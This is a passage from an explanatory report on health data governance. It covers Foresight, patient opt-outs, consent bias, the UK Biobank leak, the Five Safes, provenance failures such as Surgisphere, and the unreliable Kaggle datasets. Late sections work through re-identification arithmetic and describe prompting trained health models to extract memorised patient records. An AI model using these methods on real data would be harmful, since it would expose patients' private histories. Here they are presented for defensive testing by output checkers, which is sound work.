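The second argument is that removing names did not make the records anonymous. If a woman has given birth three times, the dates of her maternity care are almost certainly unique, so someone who knew them could find her records and read the rest of her history. The argument is sound, and UK guidance treats coded records like these as personal data. But the argument is weaker as evidence of actual harm, because only approved researchers could see the records and no one has shown that they tried to identify anyone.

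The third argument is about refusal. Patients with a Type 1 opt-out were not in the GP dataset, but ZME Science reported that their hospital visits and vaccinations could still go into the model. The National Data Opt-Out did not remove these records either. medConfidential accepts that the NHS could set that opt-out aside for genuine pandemic work, so the answer to the third argument depends on the answer to the first.

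According to medConfidential, the ICO found that NHS England was the data controller and HDR UK was not, and accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a Covid project. The ICO's reasoning is hard to check. The ICO (2025) withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England when someone requested it, and the campaigners believe the investigation report is not public.

#### The 2026 preprint and the position now

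In August 2026 the research team published a preprint about the model. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* quotes the preprint at length. Before the pause, the team had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset, and had run initial tests of its predictions of Covid-19 outcomes. The team had not yet asked NHS England to check and release those results.

The campaigners conclude that no released results supported the publicity of May 2025. This is a fair criticism of NHS England's claim, in its case study, that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits" for healthcare. Nobody outside the secure environment can yet tell how well the model works, and the criticism does not show that it fails.

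medConfidential also argues that the preprint contradicts what HDR UK told the regulator, because it directs people who want the data to an HDR UK email address and credits a senior member of the organisation with coordinating approvals. This evidence is thin. An organisation can handle enquiries and paperwork without having the final decision, and Merron's account gives NHS England a veto over every project.

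Foresight was still on hold when the campaigners wrote, and its team had not applied to the independent advisers. They report that other projects from the same programme did apply, that the advisers at first did not support most of them, and that the researchers then improved their applications.

The government has meanwhile opened the same GP data to research beyond Covid-19 through a legal order made in February 2026. Gray (2026) briefs NHS England's board on the order in *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*. An approved study can receive its participants' GP records only if they explicitly consented to share their data with it, or if the law on people who lack mental capacity allows it. UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England were the first three to seek approval. NHS England audited how they had obtained consent and found it satisfactory.

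Doctors' representatives had warned that reusing the dataset without asking patients again could damage trust, according to Digital Health News' *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025). The health department replied that explicit consent was a condition. Both can be true, because a person may have joined a study years before anyone collected this dataset. The order would not restart Foresight in its original form, since most of the 57 million people have never joined such a study.

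### Does refusal work in practice?

A right to refuse is of little use if patients can't find the opt-out form. In *MyChart and a major hospital said I could opt out* (2026), Alex Rosenblat, a researcher at the American news organisation CalMatters, describes trying to opt out of sharing her own health data. She reports that she needed a notary, staff gave her wrong information and the hospital would not honour its own policies. Her earlier article for The Markup (2026) describes a privacy notice that ended with only one button she could choose, "I accept". To refuse, she could either use an opt-out form, which the notice didn't link to, or agree first and send an email later.

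Patients who refuse can also lose their appointments. Shira Fischer, a Boston physician, told Rosenblat about a speech clinic that wanted to record her child's sessions and use the recordings for training. When she objected, the clinic refused to change the form and would not see the child unless she signed it.

These accounts come from one reporter and the people she spoke to, so they can't show how often refusals fail. They also mostly concern sharing between clinics, marketing and staff training rather than research pools. Patients who successfully refused those uses might still have their records in research data. UCLA Health (2024), a Californian hospital system, lets patients leave its health information exchange, through which providers share records, but warns them that this will not stop permitted sharing for research. A patient could easily mistake this opt-out for one that covers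 research.

#### Withdrawing after training

Withdrawal becomes harder once a model has been trained on the record, because deleting a patient's row from the database leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The team could still delete her record and retrain the model from the beginning, so ZME Science went too far when it reported that removing one person from a trained model such as Foresight is impossible. Retraining would take seconds for the kidney team's logistic regression, but it could take a large amount of computing for a model with billions of training events, and no one would do that for each withdrawal.

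Researchers have developed methods that require less computation. One is to divide the patients into, say, ten groups, train a separate model on each group and average the ten predictions. If a patient withdraws, the team retrains only the model for that patient's group, which takes about a tenth of the computation. But each model is trained on only a tenth of the data, so if there were 171 cases of kidney failure, each would have about 17.

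In federated learning, the hospital can leave the woman out of the next round, but her record has already influenced the shared parameters, and every hospital may have a copy of them. To remove her influence completely, all the hospitals would have to repeat the training. If the network uses secure aggregation, the coordinator cannot even subtract her hospital's old updates, because it can read only the hospitals' combined updates.

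Consent forms should therefore state what withdrawal means. A hospital could promise to exclude a patient's records from future training, delete them from existing datasets, or retrain existing models without them. Only the first is easy for every kind of model. A team could also collect withdrawals and retrain on a fixed date, perhaps once a year, when it would need to update the model anyway.

### Who is lost when patients choose

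Every refusal shrinks the dataset, and refusals can make it less representative. A 2023 systematic review by de Man and colleagues compared opt-in systems, where researchers may use a record only if the patient agrees, with opt-out systems, where they may use it unless the patient objects. It covered 15 studies of the reuse of routine health data. Across the studies that asked people to opt in, 84% agreed on average. In the one study that used only an opt-out, 96.8% stayed in.

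In one study that tried both methods, the gap was much wider. Only 21% of patients opted in, while 95.6% stayed in under the opt-out. This comparison is more useful because the setting was the same, though it comes from a single study. The difference between 21% and 84% suggests that how staff ask matters a great deal. Asking in person during a visit will get more answers than sending a letter.

Applied to the kidney study, and assuming that patients with and without kidney failure respond alike, those two rates would give:

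| | All records | Opt-out (95.6%) | Opt-in (21%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,800 | 5,545 | 1,218 |
| Cases of kidney failure | 171 | 163 | 36 |
| Cases at the rural hospital | 6 | about 6 | about 1 |

The opt-out hardly affects the study, but the opt-in removes most of the reason for pooling, because three hospitals together would have fewer cases than the coastal hospital has alone.

De Man and colleagues also found that people who opted in were more often male and had more education, higher incomes and higher social status. This is consent bias, a systematic difference between the people who agree and the whole group. Suppose half of a hospital's patients live in richer areas, where 2% develop kidney failure, and half in poorer areas, where 4% do. The true rate is 3%. If 30% of the first half and 12% of the second agree to take part, the overall consent rate is again 21%, but the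 rate of kidney failure in the data is

(0.30 × 2% + 0.12 × 4%) / (0.30 + 0.12) ≈ 2.6%

A model trained on these patients could underestimate the average risk by about a seventh. If the records include each patient's area, the team can count every patient from a poorer area 2.5 times to restore the balance. This works only if the people who agreed resemble their neighbours who did not. The estimates for poorer patients remain less precise, because counting patients more than once can't replace the lost cases.

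Opt-outs can cause bias too if objectors cluster in one place or group. If a health service overrides patients' expectations to get complete data, more of them may opt out, leaving the data less complete. In June 2021 more than a million people in England opted out during a row over a plan to collect GP records nationally. The government put the plan on hold.

### Who should decide?

The argument for a duty to share records starts from the benefit patients get from past research. Doctors know how to treat a woman's kidneys because researchers studied earlier patients. If letting researchers study her record would burden her very little and could save someone's life, she arguably ought to allow it, just as a passer-by ought to pull a child out of a shallow pond. Philosophers call this a duty of easy rescue. Consent bias strengthens the argument, because a refusal can make a model less accurate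 for other people like her.

The argument's weak point is the claim that patients risk almost nothing by sharing their records. A leak could harm a patient with HIV or a psychiatric diagnosis far more than a patient with a broken wrist. The benefit is also less certain than in the pond example, since most prediction models never reach patients, and a company may take part of the benefit as profit. Even if patients have a moral duty to help, that does not automatically entitle others to use their records without asking.

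Supporters of individual control appeal to medical confidentiality. They argue that patients tell doctors things they tell nobody else, and that some will stop if they expect the information to be shared. medConfidential takes this view in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), arguing that researchers should use only the data of people who want it used. The group also wants the NHS App to show patients every project that uses their records.

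Control of this kind has limits. Few people could judge a hundred projects a year, and many sign forms without reading them. A parent's genetic diagnosis also reveals something about her children, who haven't consented. An individual can accept or refuse a project but can't negotiate better terms. A legal data trust of the kind Delacroix and Lawrence propose is meant to make such negotiation possible.

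Under collective decision-making, a body such as a public panel, a trustee or a parliament decides for patients as a group. It can set terms for commercial use and consider risks to a whole community. But a majority can overrule people with more to lose, and the outcome depends on who sits on the body. Foresight had public contributors and an approvals board, yet the GPs who had supplied part of the data learned of it late. *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026), written by a trainee GP in London, warns that proposed changes in England would shift control of patient records from clinicians to politicians.

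For a study like the kidney model, an opt-out under a clear public decision seems most defensible. The risk to each patient is low if the records stay in the hospitals, and an opt-in could leave the team with too few cases to build the model. But an opt-out is justified only if patients have had a real chance to object. The hospitals would need to tell patients about the study before training begins, describe its purpose narrowly enough that they could recognise if their records were used for something else, and accept refusals without requiring a notary.

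## Who controls access, and what happens when a user breaks the rules?

Even when there is a legal basis for sharing records, someone must decide which researchers may use them and make sure those researchers keep to the terms. In April 2026, sellers on a Chinese shopping site offered health data about British volunteers, some of it exported from a platform meant only for approved researchers.

### From application to output check

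The data came from UK Biobank, a cohort of 500,000 volunteers who joined between 2006 and 2010, rather than a pool of hospital records. The volunteers answered questions about their health, gave samples and agreed that researchers around the world, including those at companies, could follow them through their medical records. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee report (UK Biobank, 2026) describes the access process in detail, and most of the steps would be familiar to people who run a hospital data trust.

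A research institution must show a record of genuine health research and must not be in a country under sanctions. Staff check that each researcher belongs to a recognised organisation. The team then describes its project, lists the data it needs and promises to publish the findings. An Access Committee oversees applications, with advice from an ethics centre in Oxford. It can refer difficult applications to a separate ethics committee or a panel of participants.

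If the application succeeds, the institution signs a Material Transfer Agreement, a contract that usually lasts three years. The contract forbids the institution to sell the data or pass them on, and requires it to delete any copies at the end. The institution must confirm every year that it is complying. UK Biobank also checks whether published papers match the approved project and whether their authors were registered on it.

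Since 2024, most researchers using UK Biobank data have had to analyse it remotely on its Research Analysis Platform. In a full secure data environment, a person or a program also inspects every file before it leaves, to make sure it contains results and not patients' records. UK Biobank's platform had no such check.

Output checkers have to look for hidden counts that can be worked out from other figures, as well as for names. Suppose the kidney team wants to take out a table of kidney failure cases: 120 at the city hospital, 45 at the coastal hospital, 6 at the rural hospital and 171 in total. If the checker hides the 6 because it is small, anyone can still recover it by subtracting 120 and 45 from 171. In its guidance for publications, UK Biobank therefore tells researchers to leave hidden counts out of the total as well, or to round every figure and add up the rounded ones.

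### The Five Safes

Many secure data environments organise these controls under five headings called the Five Safes, which grew out of a model that the UK's Office for National Statistics published in 2003.

| Heading | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Only vetted researchers use the data | A student logs in with a colleague's account |
| Safe projects | Researchers use the data only for the approved purpose | A team approved to study kidney failure uses the records to set insurance prices |
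| Safe data | The records do not directly identify anyone | A dataset keeps a rare occupation that only one person in the area has |
| Safe settings | Researchers work where they cannot easily lose or copy the data | A researcher posts analysis code on a public website with patients' data attached |
| Safe outputs | Nothing that leaves describes an individual | A user copies patients' rows into a new file and downloads it as "results" |

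The five headings can be interpreted in many ways. UK Biobank believed it followed all five, but for many years its "safe setting" was whatever computer the researcher's institution used, under a contract that required good security. For "safe outputs", it reviewed researchers' publications, which can catch a table with small counts but not a file that someone downloads and never publishes.

*Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), by the campaign group medConfidential, dates from the month before the incident. It describes the platform as a trusted research environment "seemingly without output checking" and points out that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes.

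In July 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care published its own guidance on access to genetic data, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). The guidance is also built around the Five Safes, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026).

### The UK Biobank incident

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, probably in China, emailed UK Biobank to warn that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank, from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone could download for free. Three appeared to offer data on individual participants.

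The first listing described records for all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes. UK Biobank's staff posed as a buyer, and the seller sent screenshots. UK Biobank compared them with its own systems and traced the data to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The lead researcher there reported that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login, exported the data and put them up for sale.

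The third listing led to Tongji Hospital, where the lead researcher similarly said that a temporary employee had gained access through a registered researcher's account.

The second listing is still unexplained. A screenshot in it showed participant codes that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. But the dataset the Beijing team obtained from the seller was one that UK Biobank had supplied to a different project, led by a hospital in Shanghai. UK Biobank banned the Beijing hospital and its partner, and may reconsider the bans once the investigation ends.

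#### How the data got out

In August 2024 UK Biobank marked its own data files on the platform as non-downloadable. Researchers could still download files they had made themselves, because they need their results to write papers. There was no check on what those files contained, and the only safeguards against misuse were a rule and a training course. A user could therefore open the participants' data, change the file slightly, save it under a new name and download it as if it were a research result.

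The company that runs the platform checked for unusual downloads only after they had happened. Neither these checks nor UK Biobank's internet searches found the listings. UK Biobank learned of them from an anonymous email, and might never have found out otherwise.

UK Biobank was already planning an output check, which it needed to obtain NHS certification and to add GP records to its data. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England that researchers would not get the GP records on the platform until the check existed. Meanwhile, thousands of projects could use other sensitive data, including hospital diagnoses, without the check. The delay was mainly due to scale. UK Biobank estimated that checking files by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it chose the slower option of developing an automated system.

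#### The closure and the recommendations

Alibaba removed the listings after the UK and Chinese governments became involved. On 23 April, UK Biobank shut its platform to everyone, stopping analyses that were still running, and emailed 28,582 researchers. A minister told Parliament about the incident the same day. UK Biobank did not email participants until 28 April to 1 May, and it sent the last letters on 7 May, so many participants learned of the incident from the news. By 22 May, 158 participants had confirmed their withdrawal, or about one in 2,700 of those UK Biobank could contact.

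In June the Oversight Committee made nine recommendations, all of which UK Biobank has accepted:

1. Report incidents to a standing committee of the board within 24 hours.
2. Be ready to email or write to every participant on the same day.
3. Commission an outside review of security.
4. Review how researchers get access, who oversees it and whether penalties should be tougher.
5. Set up a security team to look for misuse and leaked data.
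6. Get researchers to delete downloaded copies, and audit whether they have.
7. Stop participants' records from leaving the platform, at first with manual checks.
8. Commission research on the risk of re-identification, together with other research resources.
9. Reconsider how much risk the board is willing to accept.

The seventh deals directly with how the data got out. An output check would stop someone from downloading half a million rows, but not from photographing a screen, so the committee is too confident in expecting that an incident like this "should no longer be possible" once outputs are checked. A check also does nothing about data downloaded years ago. Between 2012 and 2024, UK Biobank let more than 4,000 projects download participants' data. About 1,200 projects with downloaded copies were still running in April 2026, and some 700 institutions had not confirmed that they had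 deleted theirs.

The committee acknowledges that there is much it could not establish. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data, although a contractor working for it obtained an extract from the third listing. The accounts of who exported what come mainly from the hospitals involved, which had an interest in blaming junior or temporary staff. The committee was also not fully independent. Three of its five members sat on UK Biobank's board, and its secretary was UK Biobank's general counsel, one of the executives the committee interviewed.

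#### Reopening

In the summer, UK Biobank's chief executive, Collins (2026), announced in *UKB-RAP* a gradual reopening from September. Researchers would not be able to download anything at first. A manual check with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027, though the committee's detailed timetable says the automated check will not be finished until between April and June.

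UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* set three conditions. Outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, the public bodies that supply health records had to approve, and each institution had to be up to date with its training, annual reports and deletions. The platform did not reopen in September. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), Collins announced on 22 October that an independent security firm had confirmed that the platform met the requirements, but UK Biobank was still waiting for the government and the health-data bodies. By 26 November, a notice for the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) described the dataset as "reopening" in stages and advertised a briefing on 16 December about what researchers could take off the platform.

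### Which lessons apply to hospital records?

UK Biobank's participants chose to join and could leave, and UK Biobank could write to most of them. Patients in a hospital pool usually never agreed to take part, and the people running the pool often don't have their names or addresses. OneFlorida, for example, would have to ask each hospital to contact its own patients. A similar leak from a pool could do more damage to trust, because patients would learn about the pool and the leak at the same time.

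The technical lessons apply almost unchanged to pooled hospital records. Users of any hospital network might lend a login to a colleague, and any platform that lets researchers download their own files needs a way to check those files. A data trust that sends out copies of its data, as OneFlorida does but Cosmos and N3C do not, is in the same position as UK Biobank before 2024.

Giving each project its own set of patient codes is an easy precaution. If the data turn up for sale, the codes show which project they came from, though they do not prevent a leak. UK Biobank could name the projects within days largely because it could match leaked data to what it had released.

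In a federated network, the same breach could still happen on a smaller scale, because each hospital's staff can access that hospital's converted database.

### Why vetting is not enough

Inoue and Viberg Johansson, in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, use the incident to argue that data custodians focus too much on deciding who gets access. Every institution involved had passed UK Biobank's review, so a stricter review would probably have approved them too. They call for continuous governance, in which the custodian monitors how people use the data, brings in outside auditors and can intervene when problems arise.

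The two explained cases support them, for a slightly different reason. The people who exported the data had never been vetted. A committee's review of a professor does not help if the professor's student has the password. Requiring a second code at login makes a stolen password less useful, but a colleague who is willing to share a password can also share the code.

An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre considers the end of downloads the most important change, because the old arrangement was "built on trust". This seems right for most of the data, since blocking downloads prevents some misuse that a custodian could otherwise only detect afterwards through logs and audits.

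#### What tighter control costs

Because of the closure, researchers missed thesis deadlines, lost conference submissions and had funded time they could not use. UK Biobank extended all projects by six months and did not charge for storage, but this was little help to a doctoral student whose funding ended in the summer. UK Biobank postponed its next data release to the first half of 2027 (*When will there be any new data releases?*, 2026).

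Some drawbacks are permanent, such as the delay an output check adds every time a researcher wants a graph or a table. Researchers who can work only on the platform are also limited to the software it offers. When UK Biobank ended most downloads in 2024, researchers who study medical images objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed. UK Biobank had to grant exemptions, and about 200 institutions have one.

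Inoue and Viberg Johansson warn that slow or awkward systems can make data less safe, because busy researchers bypass them, for example by keeping files on their own computers or sending them informally. They suggest quick approval for routine, low-risk work and closer supervision for riskier uses, including training models. For the kidney team, the system could automatically release tables in which every count is above ten, while a person examines the finished model.

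### How someone can be re-identified

The data on sale contained no names, but patients might still be identifiable. Suppose the kidney team's 5,800 records leak. They include each patient's sex, year of birth, postcode district and the month of any hospital admission. A man who knows that his neighbour was a patient at one of the hospitals could search for a woman born in 1961, living in his postcode district and admitted in March 2021, when he remembers the ambulance coming.

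Assume that half the patients are women, that their birth years are spread evenly over 50 years, that they live in 20 districts of equal size, and that 1% of patients are admitted in any one month. The number of other people who would match her description by chance is about

5,800 × 1/2 × 1/50 × 1/20 × 1/100 ≈ 0.03

If he finds one matching record, it is almost certainly hers. He can then read everything else in it, perhaps including a psychiatric diagnosis she has told nobody about.

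The team could make this much harder by giving ages in ten-year bands, removing the district and giving only the year of admission. About 12% of patients might be admitted in a year, so the number of other matches becomes

5,800 × 1/2 × 1/5 × 12/100 ≈ 70

The man could no longer tell which record was hers, but the team could no longer study differences between districts or use real dates. The calculation also treats the facts as unrelated. In a real dataset, some patients stand out far more than average, such as a young man on dialysis in a village of pensioners.

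UK Biobank uses similar methods. It does not tell researchers which hospital admitted a participant, and it blurs faces in brain scans. It gives locations only on request, normally to the nearest square kilometre, or to a 10-kilometre square where few people live.

UK Biobank knows of no case in which someone re-identified a participant without the participant's help. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who had identified a neighbour would have no reason to report it, and UK Biobank did not notice its data on a public shopping site until a stranger emailed. The committee accepts that a determined person could identify a participant by combining the data with other public information, though not easily. It also acknowledges that research on the risk suffers from "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour", so it recommended a new study. That study is meant to account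 for newer AI models, which could make it quicker to search social media for matching details.

### When the output is a trained model

An output checker can read a table. A trained model is much harder to judge, and how much harder depends on its type.

The kidney team's logistic regression has only a handful of weights, so a checker can look at all of them. The main worry would be a weight for a very rare diagnosis, which might reflect a single patient. A decision tree sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no questions. If only one patient fits the branch "female, aged 34, creatinine above 6: kidney failure", releasing the model reveals her record. A checker can prevent this by requiring a minimum number of patients in every branch, such as ten. A nearest-neighbour model is riskier because it predicts a patient's outcome by looking up the most similar past patients, so the model file has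 to contain their records.

A large neural network may consist of billions of numbers, and no one can tell by reading them whether the model has memorised a patient's data. The Oversight Committee sees "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' data to reproduce some of those data.

#### Testing for memorisation

Instead of reading the model, a tester can attack it by giving it the first part of a patient's history and asking it to fill in the rest. The model can answer correctly without having memorised the record. For example, it may predict metformin for a patient with diabetes because most people with diabetes take it.

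The tester therefore needs a comparison with patients who were not in the training data. Suppose the model correctly fills in a hidden diagnosis for 400 of 1,000 such patients. If it also gets about 400 right among 1,000 training patients, it has learned general patterns. If it gets 550 right, the extra 150 suggest that it has memorized some of their records. The tester should also check rare diagnoses separately, because patients with them have the most to lose and a small overall difference could hide a large one in this group.

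Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues tested a publicly available model of coded health records in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025). They prompted the model with different amounts of information about a patient and tried to distinguish memorised details from ordinary medical prediction. The model was more likely to reveal further details when the prompt contained more information about the patient. This limits the practical danger somewhat, because a person who needs a dozen of a patient's laboratory results to extract one more fact probably already has access to her record. Extraction is more worrying if it requires only age, sex and one unusual diagnosis.

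#### Tools for checkers

GRAIMatter, a British project led from the University of Dundee, published recommendations in 2022 for secure data environments that are asked to release trained models. One of the main ones is that researchers and checkers should discuss the model before training starts, because some types of model are so risky that no later check can make them safe.

SACRO-ML is free software for the same job. It can warn researchers when they choose risky settings, such as a decision tree with very small branches. It can also simulate attacks on a finished model, including attempts to work out whether a particular patient was in the training data. It can then write a report that gives the checker a measure of the risk, which they couldn't get by reading the model file.

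A good result shows only that the model resisted the attacks the software tried. Someone may invent a better attack next year, and by then the model may be on computers in many hospitals. It may be safer to keep a large model inside the secure environment and let approved users send it questions, as NHS England did with Foresight during its development. But a hospital using the model for patient care would need a reliable connection to it, and someone would have to watch for users who try to extract records through their questions.

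In federated learning, every site receives the combined model after each round, and the output checker doesn't review it first unless the hospitals agree otherwise. The kidney team should have someone test the final model before a fourth hospital gets a copy.

### The Health Data Research Service

Researchers in the UK often have to apply separately to several bodies for data about the same patients. UK Biobank depends on separate suppliers of health records in England, Scotland and Wales, and needed their approval to reopen. In April 2025 the government and Wellcome, a medical research charity, announced up to £600 million for a Health Data Research Service, including up to £100 million from Wellcome. The service is meant to give researchers a single access point for national health data, an idea that resembles the European Union's health data access bodies.

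A single access point could apply the same checks to everyone and afford specialist staff that a small data trust could not. But a mistake there could affect every user at once. When UK Biobank closed one platform, tens of thousands of researchers lost access on the same morning.

medConfidential points out that the service has funding for only five years. That is short for an organisation that patients are supposed to trust with decisions about their records, and studies of slow diseases such as kidney failure can easily last longer. The group also complains that HDR UK has faced no consequences over Foresight. The two bodies are separate, despite their similar names. The regulator's finding that HDR UK was not the data controller may explain why it escaped any penalty. Even so, the complaint raises a practical question for the new service, which will need to make clear who is answerable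 when a project it has approved goes beyond its permission.

The service is also different from the NHS Federated Data Platform, which a group of companies led by Palantir supplies to NHS England. Hospitals use that platform mainly to run care, such as managing waiting lists, scheduling operations and planning discharges. Despite its name, it is not the kind of federated research network that would train the kidney model, and researchers do not apply to it for data. A National Data Opt-Out therefore does not stop a hospital from using the platform to arrange a patient's operation, even if the patient opted out because they distrust Palantir.

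## Can anyone show where pooled data came from?

UK Biobank could trace leaked files to particular projects because it had kept a record of what it released. Researchers who use pooled data need to trace records in the other direction, back to the hospitals and patients they came from, but they can't always do this. In 2020 two leading medical journals published studies of a hospital database that nobody outside one small company had inspected. By 2026 researchers had built more than a hundred prediction models from two public datasets whose origin nobody could establish.

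A provenance record should answer four questions. Suppose the kidney team's training data include a creatinine result of 2.1 mg/dL.

| Question | A good answer | What can go wrong without one |
|---|---|---|
| Which institution and patient did it come from? | The coastal hospital, patient code 4471 | The patient may appear twice, or may not exist |
| Under what permission? | An ethics-board waiver for kidney research | The team may have no right to use the result |
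| What did anyone do to it? | A script converted it from 186 µmol/L | A unit error goes unnoticed |
| When did it become known? | The laboratory released it at 11:40 on 12 June | The model learns from facts that doctors did not yet have |

### One result, from the laboratory to the training table

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a vocabulary for provenance records called PROV. It has three basic terms. An entity is a thing, such as a blood sample, a value or a file. An activity is something that uses entities or produces new ones. An agent is the person, organisation or program responsible for an activity. In these terms, the history of the creatinine result might look like this:

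| Activity | Entity it used | Entity it produced | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure creatinine, 12 June, 11:25 | Blood sample taken at 09:10 | 186 µmol/L | Laboratory analyser |
| Release the result, 12 June, 11:40 | 186 µmol/L | Entry in the patient's EHR | Laboratory technician |
| Convert to OMOP, 1 July, script version 3.2 | EHR entry | 2.1 mg/dL with a LOINC code | Hospital data engineer |
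| Remove identifiers, 2 July | OMOP row | Row for patient code 4471 | Honest broker |
| Build the training table, 20 July | Row for patient code 4471 | One cell in the training table | Kidney team's analyst |

The team can trace the result back, row by row, to the blood sample. If version 3.2 of the script used the wrong conversion factor, the team can also work forwards, listing every value that version produced and correcting only those. The record can include the ethics board's waiver as another entity that the broker used when preparing the data.

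Hospital data often lack a trail showing where they came from. *Applying the FAIR principles to data in a hospital* (Queralt-Rosinach, Kaliyaperumal and colleagues, 2022) follows measurements of immune-system proteins in Covid-19 patients at Leiden University Medical Center. The results began in a laboratory's Excel file. Staff processed them by hand and moved them into a research data-entry system, then into the hospital's data warehouse. A tool attached to the warehouse could describe how, when and by whom the data had been collected, but only in a form for human readers, and its dataset identifiers were not permanent. The trail is most likely to be lost at the manual step, because software can't log changes to a spreadsheet unless the spreadsheet keeps a history.

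### Surgisphere

Surgisphere was a company near Chicago with 11 employees. In May 2020 its founder, Sapan Desai, co-authored two prominent Covid-19 papers that used a database the company said it had compiled from hospitals around the world. The *New England Journal of Medicine* paper cited 169 hospitals. The *Lancet* paper covered 96,032 patients at 671 hospitals, according to *Antimalarial and cytotoxic drugs on COVID-19 and the cardiovascular burden*. It linked the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to a higher risk of death. The World Health Organization then paused recruitment to the hydroxychloroquine arm of its international trial, according to CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study*.

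Outsiders became suspicious without seeing any patient's record. Specialists had never heard of the database, and nobody could explain how such a small company had negotiated agreements with more than 600 hospitals. The figures for Australia included a hospital in Asia. More than 180 scientists signed a letter asking for the full dataset, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Major Study That Raised Concerns About Hydroxychloroquine Has Been Retracted*. The authors corrected some of the data but stood by their conclusions.

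The *Lancet* paper's other three authors then tried to arrange an independent audit. Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset, its client contracts or its own audit report, saying this would breach client agreements and confidentiality. On 4 June the three retracted the paper because they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources" (Axios, *Medical journal retracts study that fueled hydroxychloroquine concerns*, 2020). The *New England Journal* paper's authors retracted theirs too, because not all of them had been able to see the raw data.

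The paper's authors said they retracted it because they could not verify the data, which is a narrower claim than that someone had invented them. The *Lancet*'s editor, Richard Horton, called the paper "a fabrication". An employee later told the *New York Times* that she knew of only one hospital that had signed a contract with the company.

The same database had already influenced treatment. An April 2020 preprint reported that 0.7% of Covid patients given the antiparasitic drug ivermectin died, compared with 18.6% of those not given it, according to *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19*. Several Latin American health authorities recommended the drug partly because of this preprint, which its authors withdrew at the end of May.

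#### What a reader could have checked

Kohane, Aronow and colleagues (2021), in *What Every Reader Should Know About Studies Using Electronic Health Record Data*, argue that reviewers familiar with hospital records should have spotted the problems before publication. Their consortium of 96 researchers, who studied Covid-19 using records from hospitals in seven countries, proposed six questions:

1. **How complete are the data?** Both retracted papers claimed to have obtained 100% of the EHR data. A credible study lists the tests and codes it obtained.
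2. **How did the team collect and handle them?** One blood test can have dozens of local codes at each hospital, so the paper should explain how the team translated them.
3. **What types of data did it use?** If a program extracted facts from doctors' notes, someone should have tested it on notes of the same kind and in the same language.
4. **Did the analysis allow for differences between hospitals?** Several European countries forbid hospitals to record patients' self-reported race, for example, so a worldwide dataset should have gaps.
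5. **Can others inspect the data and code?** Patients' records can rarely leave a hospital, but researchers can share their code and each hospital's totals.
6. **Did the right people take part?** A study across many hospitals needs people who know each one's records, and the paper should name them as authors.

The last question would have been the easiest to apply to the *Lancet* paper, which had four authors but reported data from 671 hospitals. Kohane and colleagues also point out that hospitals need provenance records to comply with privacy rules. A genuine network may have to keep its data confidential under those rules, so it may be unable to share the data, but it should be able to name the officials who approved access. These checks rely partly on reputation, which makes publication harder for a new network with few connections. Such a network can still answer most of the questions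 by giving an editor its hospitals' telephone numbers.

### The same scans under different names

The origin of pooled data can be lost even when every record is real. During the pandemic, people merged public collections of chest scans and republished them under new names. Roberts and colleagues warned in a 2021 review, *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, that a team could unknowingly train a model on one collection and test it on another that contained some of the same images. They examined 62 studies in detail and judged none of the models fit for clinical use, because of flawed methods or biased data.

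Suppose a team tests its model on 1,000 scans, and 400 of them are copies of scans it used for training. The model classifies 95% of the copies correctly but only 70% of the new scans. The team will report

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%

A hospital that buys the model should expect 70%, and perhaps less if its scanner is different.

A hash function can find exact copies of a scan, but finding resized or compressed copies requires software that compares the images themselves. A provenance record would have shown that both collections came from the same source.

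### Models built on datasets of unknown origin

Kaggle is a website owned by Google where anyone can upload a dataset for others to practise on. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, traced the use of two of its datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes. They checked both against nine items on data sources from TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting prediction models. Both scored zero, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university where most of the team works. Nobody could say when, where, why or how the data were collected.

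Researchers had nevertheless used the two datasets in 125 peer-reviewed studies of prediction models. There was evidence that three models had been used in clinical practice, a medical device patent cited one, and 86 review articles cited the models. Eleven more had been turned into computer or phone tools, and two of these, both stroke calculators, were still online, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*.

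The evidence that these models were used in clinics seems to come largely from the studies' own claims. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) describes one article that said a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another that claimed a successful diagnosis of stroke, and a third that said its model was being deployed in a local heart clinic. People who are careless about where their data came from may also exaggerate how their model is used. Nobody has identified a patient who was harmed, but any hospital that did use one of these models was relying on predictions with no known connection to real patients.

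The preprint, quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026), described the datasets as "likely to be simulated or fabricated", but the published abstract says only that the team could not verify their authenticity. The datasets contain thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values, whereas real hospital data usually have many gaps because doctors don't order every test for everyone. These patterns make fabrication plausible, though an uploader could also have removed incomplete rows or copied real ones.

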